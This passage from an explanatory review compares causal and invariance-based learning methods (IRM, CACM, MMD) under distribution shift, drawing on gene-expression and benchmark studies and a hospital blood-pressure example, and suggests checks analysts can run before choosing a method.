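| Ordinary training | Nothing | 30.9 | 61.9 | 25.2 |
| MMD | The representation | 29.7 | 62.2 | 24.1 |
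| C-MMD | The representation, given the label | 29.4 | 62.3 | 32.2 |
| IRM | The label, given the representation | 50.0 | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| CACM | Depends on how each attribute is related to the label | 70.4 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

On colour, IRM does better than ordinary training but only as well as guessing. CACM, the method that Kaur and colleagues propose, does much better, but it needs recorded attributes and knowledge of how each one is related to the label, which generally can't be determined from the data. Even the correct constraints are only necessary conditions, so a representation can satisfy them and still fail in a new environment.

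### Tests with known interventions

Experiments are more informative than surveys in one respect, because researchers know what they changed. In the two earlier gene-expression tests, the ranking of the methods depended on which interventions the training data included.

Kostin and colleagues used another gene dataset, with nine genes as covariates and a tenth as the response. They trained on unaltered cells and three kinds of intervention. No subset of covariates passed the test of invariant causal prediction, and they attribute this to the many unobserved variables in the cell. They therefore gave their selection procedure all 512 possible subsets and a growing number of target responses. They also tested the procedure on the Causal Chamber, a physical device with a light tunnel whose parts experimenters can alter one at a time. There they could restrict the candidates to subsets that were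 invariant across three training environments. They say the results validate their theory, but the main text presents them as error curves without numerical values.

A drug trial also provides a known intervention. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while suppressing information about attributes such as tissue. On data from a study of the drug elamipretide, the network distinguished the baseline groups in every comparison, whereas conventional models failed in at least one. This is a single study, and Paul and colleagues point out that gene activity doesn't cause a mouse's chronological age, so a stable prediction isn't evidence of a causal effect.

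### Do the methods fail, or do the benchmarks test something else?

The benchmark results could mean that causal methods don't work in practice, or that the benchmarks contain shifts for which the methods give no guarantee. The methods guarantee a low worst-case error only with complete sets of causes, stable mechanisms and informative training environments, whereas a benchmark measures accuracy in one target. Only 8 of the 16 tasks had two or more training environments with enough data for IRM and similar methods. Nastl and Hardt place the burden of proof on those who propose the methods, and ask them for real datasets on which the methods succeed.

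The missing guarantees explain the results better, but knowing this does little to help someone who has to predict from such data. For ordinary tabular data with moderate shifts, the evidence favours ordinary training on all available covariates unless there is a specific reason to expect a large shift in a known direction. These benchmarks provide much less evidence about anchor regression, DRIG, generative invariance and proxy methods, because neither Nastl and Hardt nor Reddy and colleagues tested them.

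### What to check before choosing a method

The training covariates already show whether there are enough environments for generative invariance and whether the environments' means differ by more than chance. If two hospitals have 200 patients each and blood pressure has a variance of 200 in both, the standard error of the difference between their means is 1.4 mmHg. A difference of 10 mmHg is clearly usable, but a difference of 1 mmHg isn't.

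The analyst can also leave out each training environment in turn and predict it from the others. This shows how well a method predicts under the kinds of shift that occur in the training data, so it is a fair test only if the target differs for similar reasons. Unlabelled target data help the analyst judge whether it does. If a covariate has the same mean in every training environment but a very different one in the target, the training data contain little evidence about the effect of that shift. If all the shifts are small, there may be no reason to replace ordinary training.

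Data from several environments can also reveal hidden confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, propose a test that works because hidden confounding can make separate mechanisms appear to change together. In the kidney example, suppose many hospitals differ only in how strongly they treat high blood pressure. Without confounding, the regression line would have an intercept of 98 in all of them. With salt as a confounder, the intercept is 98 + 0.3m in a hospital with a mean pressure of m, so it changes whenever the prescriptions do. This pattern is evidence of hidden confounding, but its absence doesn't rule confounding out, since salt also confounds the two hospitals with identical lines.

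If a particular hidden cause seems likely, it is worth looking for a recorded proxy, such as answers to a question about diet. The analyst should check that the proxy was measured the same way in every environment, and can start by adding it as an ordinary covariate.

Even a few target responses are useful. In hospital C, hospital A's regression line predicts eGFR 6 points too low on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 9. The average error therefore reaches two standard errors after about nine kidney tests. The difference in mean squared error between the regression line (118) and the causal line (100) would take about 230 tests to reach two standard errors, because squared errors vary so much from patient to patient.
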